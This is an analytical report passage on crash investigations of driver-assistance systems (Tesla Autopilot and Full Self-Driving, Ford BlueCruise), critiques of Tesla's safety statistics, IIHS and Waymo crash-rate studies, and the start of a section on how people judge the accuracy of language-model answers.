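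In the crash described in NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the driver had coffee and a bagel with him, and a witness saw him looking down at what appeared to be a phone. He told investigators that he kept a light touch on the wheel. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes on Autopilot, but both could be true because the car measured turning force, not touch. He also remembered setting the speed to 65 mph, when it was set to 80. The car detected no hands for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but it gave no warning because that version of Autopilot allowed ten minutes without hands in slow traffic.

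This driver told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. He liked to use it in carpool lanes because other cars seldom change lanes there. That was sensible, but in this crash a lane change exposed the fire truck. The board attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance, and to a design that let him disengage from driving.

Two months later in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle where an exit lane splits from the motorway. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, and the driver died. An earlier crash had wrecked the device that should have cushioned the impact. The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot and had probably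 been playing a game on his phone. Autopilot created the hazard in this crash, unlike in Williston and Culver City.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck crossed the highway, and a Model 3 travelling at 69 miles per hour went under its trailer without braking, killing the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again found inattention due to overreliance. This time the board also criticised Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for having no way to verify that manufacturers imposed such limits.

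### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

The NTSB chose these four crashes for investigation, so they can't show how common such crashes are among Autopilot crashes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, from early 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
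|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Early version of Full Self-Driving involved | 75 | 1 |
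| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA counted 49 injuries, but only among the 143 frontal crashes it examined in most detail.

For 109 of those 143 crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. An attentive driver would therefore have had five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 percent. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers over 150 metres in five seconds. Depending on the other 34 crashes, the share for all 143 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent.

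One of NHTSA's examples is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The same kind of crash had happened in Williston seven years earlier.

These times are good evidence that many of the hazards appeared early enough for an attentive driver to react. But they may overstate how much warning drivers had, because an investigator knows where the hazard was and that it mattered. An attentive driver might see a vehicle ten seconds away and need several of those seconds to realise that it isn't moving.

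NHTSA also found that drivers either didn't brake or braked less than one second before impact in 82 percent of 135 incidents. In 78 percent, they either didn't steer or steered less than one second before impact.

The 82 percent figure is weak evidence of how often drivers on Autopilot fail to respond, because a collection of crashes leaves out nearly everyone who responded well. For example, if 1,000 drivers on Autopilot approach a stopped truck that their cars fail to detect, 980 might brake in time, and NHTSA would never hear of them. If the other 20 crash, 16 of them without braking, then 80 percent of the crashes involve no braking, even though only 1.6 percent of the drivers failed to brake. Inattentive people also hit things without braking in ordinary cars, so it would be more informative to compare the 82 percent with the same figure for similar crashes in manual driving. NHTSA's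 analysis doesn't make that comparison.

### Passing the car's attention checks

NHTSA found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. Autopilot inferred attention mainly from force on the steering wheel, and the Williston driver seems to have met the requirement by touching the wheel only when a reminder appeared. After that crash, the NTSB had called steering-wheel force a poor measure of engagement.

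Turning the wheel hard enough also switched off Autopilot's steering, but its cruise control stayed on. Nobody was then steering, but the car kept its speed and its distance from other traffic, so it would have felt much as it had before.

Tesla required drivers to show they were paying attention by applying force to the wheel, but too much force turned off the automated steering. NHTSA attributed 111 crashes to drivers who had apparently turned it off this way without meaning to. It studied 55 of them closely, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The Culver City driver had told investigators something similar, that Autopilot sometimes disengaged while he was holding the wheel.

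These are cases of mode confusion, so correcting a driver's opinion of how well Autopilot steers wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Unlike Autopilot, the other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves, so a small correction didn't leave the car without steering.

### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA concluded in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, that Autopilot did a great deal of the driving but had weak checks on the driver. The agency found that this combination created "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that the gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

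This is close to a finding of overtrust, but NHTSA inferred the drivers' expectations, rather than measuring them, from their behaviour and from features of the car that could raise those expectations. Autopilot was easy to switch on, steered firmly and resisted the driver's corrections. Its name also suggested that the driver wasn't in control, while other manufacturers tended to use words such as "assist" or "team". Teoh's telephone experiment supports the claim about Autopilot's name.

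NHTSA compared Tesla with other manufacturers and described it as an industry outlier. The comparison helped the agency decide that the design was at fault, and not only the drivers. The agency did not base its description on the number of reported crashes, which depends heavily on how each company learns about crashes.

In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, covering about two million cars across every model it had produced with Autopilot. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion.

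NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the update worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and Tesla had made part of the remedy optional and easy to reverse. These crashes don't prove that the update failed, because even a very good remedy wouldn't prevent every crash. But an overconfident driver seems unlikely to opt in to stricter checks.

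### San Antonio: five seconds at a time

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they keep watching the road, which it checks with a camera that follows their eyes. This check should be harder to pass than one that uses a sensor in the steering wheel. In 2026 the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes, eight days apart in 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked.

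The first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m., killed the driver of a Honda. The Honda had stopped in the middle lane, possibly because its driver was very drunk. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's centre screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the road for a total of one second and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

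Throughout those five seconds, Ford's system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only when a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the time not watching the road, and never get an alert.

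The San Antonio driver did get two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each came after he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. Adding the final four seconds, investigators calculated that he had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. Two weeks later, he told Ford's staff that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen.

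An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The road was lit, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. But the NTSB accepted that recognising the car was stationary would have taken some effort, because traffic was light and drivers don't expect a stopped car in the middle of a clear motorway. It cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. Drivers who don't expect a hazard may therefore need much more than a quick glance at the road to notice one.

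### What Ford's cars could not do

The Ford was working as designed when it failed to slow down. Above 65 miles per hour, its cruise control did not respond to a stationary vehicle unless its sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge on a busy motorway is also dangerous. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

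The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that needs high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and such high speeds.

Ford had good reasons for the limit, but its customers had little chance of learning about it. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned in general terms that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system. It didn't mention that above 65 miles per hour, the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles. An owner who read every page could still expect the car to brake for one, especially after seeing it slow down for moving traffic many times.

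### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. A man had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down car in the left lane. A Ford hit the stationary cars at 72 mph, and both men died.

The car's monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact. But the car also saved a picture of her, taken two seconds before impact, in which she seems to be holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators therefore put another driver in the same model of car, matched her position and asked him to look directly at a phone held there. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object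 between the top of the wheel and the road.

This test is some of the most useful evidence in the report because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of the crash. Even if the object in the picture was not a phone, the system could still wrongly classify a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road.

The driver's intoxication and speed make the crash harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. At 71 miles per hour, the bend in the road gave her at most about five seconds to see the stopped cars, while at 45 she would have had almost eight. She may have had even less than five seconds, because another car swerved out of the way just ahead of her and could have hidden the stopped cars until then.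 The Ford's automatic braking would also have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

The board believed that BlueCruise contributed to the speeding. The Ford had a feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, they could set the car to go 20 miles per hour over the limit.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its driver-monitoring system count repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also credited Ford with precautions that Tesla lacked in earlier cases, such as restricting hands-free driving to mapped roads. Consumer Reports and IIHS had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems.

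### Inferring overreliance from inaction

The NTSB included overreliance among the probable causes in all six of its cases. It describes overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. By that definition, any driver who isn't monitoring the system is relying on it too much, whatever the reason, so "inattention due to overreliance" is a nearly circular explanation. To show that the automation caused the inattention, investigators need some reason to think the same person would have paid attention in an ordinary car.

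In the Williston crash, the automation clearly made the driver's behaviour possible, because nobody can go more than half an hour in an ordinary car while barely steering it. The evidence from the San Antonio crash is more mixed. People look at navigation screens in every kind of car, and the driver's last three glances at the screen were each shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends. However, he had also looked away for at least five seconds twice in half a minute, which is much harder to do while steering at 75 miles per hour.

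The Philadelphia crash is the weakest evidence of overreliance. Drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without automation, and the NTSB could neither interview this driver nor determine how much experience she had with BlueCruise. It inferred overreliance from an earlier alert and from the way she seemed to hold the phone, apparently to avoid further alerts. She might have held it in the same place in a car without automation to keep the road in view. BlueCruise may have delayed a crash by keeping her in her lane.

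The investigations also leave unclear whether drivers misunderstand these systems or understand them and stop watching anyway. NHTSA's "critical safety gap" suggests misunderstanding, but the NTSB wrote in its 2026 report that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in Philadelphia, San Antonio or any of its earlier cases. That claim is surprisingly strong given how little the board knew about the Philadelphia driver. It also conflicts with the board's finding after Williston, repeated in its Culver City report, that the driver's use of Autopilot indicated a lack of understanding of its limitations.

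The drivers probably made different mistakes. The Culver City driver knew that his car couldn't fully drive itself, so better instructions might not have made him look up from his breakfast. By contrast, if a Ford owner wrongly believes that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle, Ford could correct that belief. Recording both cases as overreliance doesn't help anyone choose between better information and better monitoring.

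### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving focus more directly on the system's own errors. In October 2024 the agency began examining four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By 2026 the investigation covered 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and the agency had upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The agency is concerned that glare, fog or dust may impair the cameras without the car detecting the problem and warning the driver in time. If so, a driver who relies on those warnings has no reason to take over until it is too late.

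Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show how dangerous the fault is, because nobody has counted how often the cameras failed in this way and the driver prevented a crash. If the cameras failed 900 times, one failure in 100 ended in a crash, but if they failed nine million times, only one in a million did. Nobody has counted the crashes that the system prevented when the sun dazzled the driver, either. Investigators can learn from nine crashes how a failure happens, which can be enough to justify fixing it, but they can't calculate whether Full Self-Driving makes people safer overall.

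NHTSA opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after dozens of reports that it had driven through red lights or into the wrong lane. An attentive driver has a better chance of catching these errors, because the driver can see a red light even when the car doesn't respond to it. The driver still has to realise quickly enough that the car isn't going to stop. NHTSA also has its own investigation of BlueCruise, opened in April 2024 after the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

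### Benavides v. Tesla

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so juries have to divide responsibility themselves. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it, much as Kyle Shanahan did seven years later. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

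In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

Tesla says McGee alone was at fault. He was speeding, wasn't looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee agreed he had made a mistake, but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and believed it would warn him and brake if something was in the way.

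His testimony is unusually direct evidence of overtrust, since most of these drivers either died or declined to explain themselves. But he is not a neutral witness, because a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to put some of the blame on his car. The jury's 33 percent is a judgement about responsibility based on the evidence in one case, not a measure of how much Autopilot raised the risk.

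According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the driver in the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, had also overridden the system. Investigators can tell from a car's data whether the driver or the system was controlling the speed, but not why the driver pressed the accelerator. A driver who pressed it by mistake would leave the same record as one who expected the car to brake anyway.

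## What crash rates show, and how company claims differ from them

Crash investigators study trips that ended in a crash. To find out whether people are safer with an automated system than without it, researchers also have to count the miles driven without a crash. They divide crashes by total miles, both with the system and without it, and compare the two rates.

### What makes a comparison fair

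Two crash rates are comparable only if they count the same kind of crash and cover miles driven on similar roads. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) notes that American interstates carried 26 percent of all miles driven in 2021 but had 10 percent of crashes. A mile on an interstate was therefore about a third as likely to involve a crash as a mile elsewhere. A system used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as driving on other roads, even if it did nothing to prevent crashes.

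The cars and drivers being compared should also be similar, because newer cars have more safety equipment. Calculating crash rates also requires mileage data, which manufacturers often don't disclose.

When a comparison counts different kinds of crashes for each fleet, the mismatch is easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally safe fleets each drive 100 million miles. In each fleet, 300 cars crash and are towed away, and airbags go off in 100 of those. The company that owns the first fleet counts only the 100 airbag crashes in its own cars, but all 300 tow-away crashes in the other fleet.

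| Fleet | Crashes that the company counts | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| The company's cars | 100 (airbag crashes) | 1,000,000 |
| Other cars | 300 (tow-away crashes) | 333,000 |

The company can now advertise that its cars go three times as far between crashes. Even if its cars were 20 percent more dangerous, with 120 airbag crashes, they would look 2.5 times as safe.

Driving more miles doesn't correct this kind of error. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving. With that many collisions, chance alone would shift the rate by only about 7 percent in either direction. The serious doubts are about what Tesla compares the rate with.

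### Tesla's "10 times safer"

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on Full Self-Driving was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that the comparison was flawed because Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its own cars with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides and got a factor of about three.

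The comparison had other faults, so Benedetti did not conclude that Full Self-Driving is three times safer than the average driver. At that time, Tesla's figure also included miles on Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on motorways. Tesla removed those miles in November 2025 and now claims that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer, but it still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. Correcting the new figure by the same proportion would reduce it to about two.

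Tesla also compares its cars, which average 4.1 years old, with all American vehicles, which average 12.8. Many of the older vehicles lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies autonomous-vehicle safety, told Reuters that "any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car".

Another problem is deciding which crashes to attribute to the system. Tesla counts a crash if Full Self-Driving was on at any point in the five seconds before it. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. If a driver takes over from the system as the situation becomes dangerous and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts that as a crash in manual driving. But the longer window also includes some crashes that the driver alone caused, such as one 20 seconds after switching the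 system off. Tesla could publish both counts to show how much the choice of window affects the total.

In a letter to NHTSA, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these criticisms and added one about missing data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla learns of crashes from signals that its cars send, and it acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to the car can stop the signal. The worst crashes may therefore be the most likely to be missing from its data. This matters most when Tesla compares its cars with the national average, because police crash records don't depend on a signal from the car. It matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, since damage can stop the signal whether a person or the software was driving.

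### Tesla's reply, and its better evidence

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it says on its website that it chose the tow-away data because the main alternative, a sample of all police-reported crashes, consists mostly of crashes that damaged only property. That is a good reason to prefer the tow-away data, but those data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have selected the crashes that matched its own.

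Tesla concedes that its estimate of the national average may be too high or too low. Some of the errors make Tesla look worse by comparison. For example, an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the official figures make human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla says the most direct comparison is between Teslas on Full Self-Driving and Teslas driven manually.

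Tesla is right about that and has published the numbers. *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe, lists airbag crashes and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025 for four types of road. Adding up the rows gives the following rates.

| Teslas driven by hand | Airbag crashes per million miles, by hand | Same, on Full Self-Driving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early cars, without active safety features | 1.18 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
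| Cars with active safety features | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Cars with active safety features, adjusted to the same mix of roads | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.9 |

The first two rows show how much the choice of comparison car matters. Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure correction, work while a person drives. Teslas without them had 2.3 times as many airbag crashes per mile as Teslas with them, although people drove both by hand. A comparison between Full Self-Driving and old cars therefore includes this difference in Full Self-Driving's apparent benefit.

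The last row adjusts for road type. Motorways accounted for 63 percent of Full Self-Driving miles, but only 46 percent of miles driven manually in cars with active safety features. With the same mix of roads for both, the advantage shrinks from 2.5 to 1.9.

A factor of 1.9 would still be a large benefit if Full Self-Driving caused it. Tesla warns that the comparison does not establish cause, because it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and Reuters cites research in which they often avoided driver assistance in difficult traffic, so crashes there would count against manual driving. The figures for Full Self-Driving also come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, while Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that Tesla's headline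 claims support no useful conclusion. The European figures are better evidence than those claims and make some benefit plausible, but it could be well below a factor of 1.9.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure the car and its supervising driver together. The statistic therefore does not apply to a driver who reads that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer and stops watching the road.

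Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has encouraged this misreading. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and then, within a month or two, allow drivers to text. Six months later Tesla had not done so, and its website still said that drivers must supervise the car. The senators argue that misleading statistics can lead people to rely too much on the system. That is likely, but their letter includes no data on how drivers respond to the numbers.

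Tesla has also used its ratio to predict how many lives Full Self-Driving could save. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish regulators it could save 32,000. That is about 87 percent of the 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025, a government estimate reported in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Tesla assumes that its cars replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each one is seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The regulators said they would "look behind headline figures".

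Reuters also interviewed nine former employees who had labelled video from Teslas to train the software. They described cars that hit animals without braking or failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, and seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust Full Self-Driving to drive them. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures happen but little evidence of how often, because the clips the company gave them to label weren't a random sample of trips.

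### Who checks the claims

When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with deceptive advertising. The commission declined to comment. As of May 2026 it had taken no enforcement action against Tesla, although some senators and consumer groups had asked it to investigate how Tesla markets both systems.

In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot. Markey and Blumenthal cited the ruling in June 2026, when they asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's figures or requested the data behind them. The ruling fits Teoh's finding that the name "Autopilot" leads people to expect more of a system, but it doesn't measure how many drivers the marketing misled or how many of them crashed as a result.

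### What partial automation adds to emergency braking

Independent researchers studying other manufacturers' systems have mostly asked whether partial automation prevents crashes that simpler safety features would not. Automatic emergency braking, a simpler feature that acts only when a crash is close, works well. In Cicchino's study for IIHS, Nissan Rogues that had it rear-ended other vehicles on motorways about half as often as Rogues without it.

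Cicchino then compared Rogues that had only emergency braking with Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. She used police reports from 17 states and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. On motorways, the cars with ProPILOT Assist had 26 percent fewer of these rear-end crashes.

Cars with ProPILOT Assist also had 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Buyers who paid for the option may have been more careful drivers, or may have driven more of their miles on motorways. Lane-departure crashes showed a similar pattern, with a larger difference in the dark, so better headlights may have contributed.

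BMWs with partial automation had 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention, but the true difference could plausibly range from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. Insurance claims also showed no clear benefit from partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found in 2021 that emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8 percent in Rogues and 13 percent in BMWs, but that adding automated steering did not reduce them further in either vehicle.

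IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like power windows or heated seats. Cicchino found that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates, but that the system probably wasn't the reason. The NTSB's 2026 report therefore isn't quite right when it summarises her study as finding that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates.

The evidence is also too weak to rule out a modest benefit. Drivers leave these systems off much of the time. If a system halved the risk of a crash while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles, cars that had it would have only 10 percent fewer motorway crashes. The BMW study could easily have missed a decrease or increase of that size. So crash rates don't establish whether the distraction researchers filmed on test tracks and roads causes more crashes overall.

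A system designed for motorways could prevent only a small share of crashes. Rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up 6 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021, and emergency braking already prevents some crashes of these types.

The cars in these studies are old designs, and newer research still leaves out some current systems. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) covers Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with emergency braking alone had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those with the fullest set of features had 39 percent fewer. That set included adaptive cruise control, but not automated steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. In June 2026 an IIHS vice president told Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data still showed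 no benefit from such systems. None of this research covers Full Self-Driving, which also drives on city streets, where most crashes happen.

### Why counting reports is misleading

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford had filed 35. These counts alone don't establish that Tesla's systems are far more dangerous than other manufacturers' systems.

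The main reason for the difference is probably that Tesla finds out about more of its crashes. NTSB investigators found that 83 percent of Tesla's reports began with data the car had sent automatically. Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

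Without the reports that began with automatic data, Tesla's share of the total falls from 85 percent to about 56 percent. That is still a large share, but nobody can say whether it is large relative to the distance Tesla owners drive with these systems on, because the order doesn't require manufacturers to report mileage. A company with a poor system and no way of detecting crashes could report the fewest crashes.

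NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, and it can do that without mileage data. But companies advertise crash rates, and NHTSA doesn't collect the data it would need to check them. Markey and Blumenthal want it to make companies report mileage, road types and the number of vehicles in use. They also object that Tesla withholds the details of its crashes as confidential.

### Waymo's crashes without a driver

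Waymo, unlike most of its competitors, publishes how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used this mileage to calculate a crash rate in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They compared Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out motorways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

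The difficulty was again the definition of a crash. During those years, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, including very minor scrapes. By contrast, people often don't report crashes, and about half of all crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues read the written description of every incident that driverless-car companies reported. They removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or had a person driving the company's car. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had been an ordinary one. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can make a light bump costly. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed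 the case. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which made the driverless cars look worse.

By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, though the true difference could plausibly be from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and about the same as the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

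Most of the human miles came from Phoenix and Los Angeles, and Waymo drove relatively little in Los Angeles, but this difference hardly affects the result. If human drivers had covered Waymo's distance in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

The judgements about police reports are subjective, but only large errors in them would cancel the difference between Waymo's rate and the human one. The researchers dismissed 308 other incidents that involved driverless Waymos, and 128 of those dismissals, or 42 percent, would have to be wrong for the two rates to match. The error was probably much smaller, because police had some involvement in only 16 percent of the incidents that the researchers dismissed across all companies. If 16 percent of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 41 percent below the human one.

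Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Waymo supplied its own mileage data. Its cars covered only part of each urban area, and the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was missing for many of the human drivers' crashes. If slow streets have fewer serious crashes per mile, some of Waymo's advantage comes from where it drives.

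Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This benefits the public if the empty trips would otherwise have been made with a driver, but it doesn't mean that a passenger's own risk is 81 percent lower.

The study gives much less information about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars hit the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers, which is strong evidence that they brake well in traffic. They collided with cyclists three times, a rate slightly above the human one, but the true rate could be anything from about 60 percent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

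Nobody died in any of these crashes, but Waymo's 50 million miles are too few to show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the rate for human drivers in the same areas, cars covering that distance would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes, so an equally deadly fleet would have a 33 percent chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, more than five times as many. The record also ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover Waymo's newer software or the cities it has entered since.

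## Experiments on trust in AI assistants that give answers and advice

Mistakes by AI assistants, unlike fatal crashes, are common enough to count within a few hours. Researchers can show someone an answer, ask how likely it is to be correct, and compare that estimate with whether the answer is actually correct.

### Why wrong answers look like right ones

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and it can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. People who don't know an answer often hesitate or use the wrong vocabulary, which warns listeners. A model's wrong answers are silent failures because they usually lack these signs.

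In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded 44 percent of GPT-3's answers as low in accuracy. These answers did not differ detectably from its better answers or the doctors' answers in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty. When 96 lay people rated a selection without knowing the sources, they called 95 percent of the accurate GPT-3 answers valid, 87 percent of the inaccurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors'. But the low grade included answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate, so lay people may have been reasonable to call some of them valid.

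*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident wording makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to each option. The probability of the option it picks is the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text.

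In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The errors were the models' own, but the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

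One measure was calibration error. Researchers sort the estimates into bins, find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

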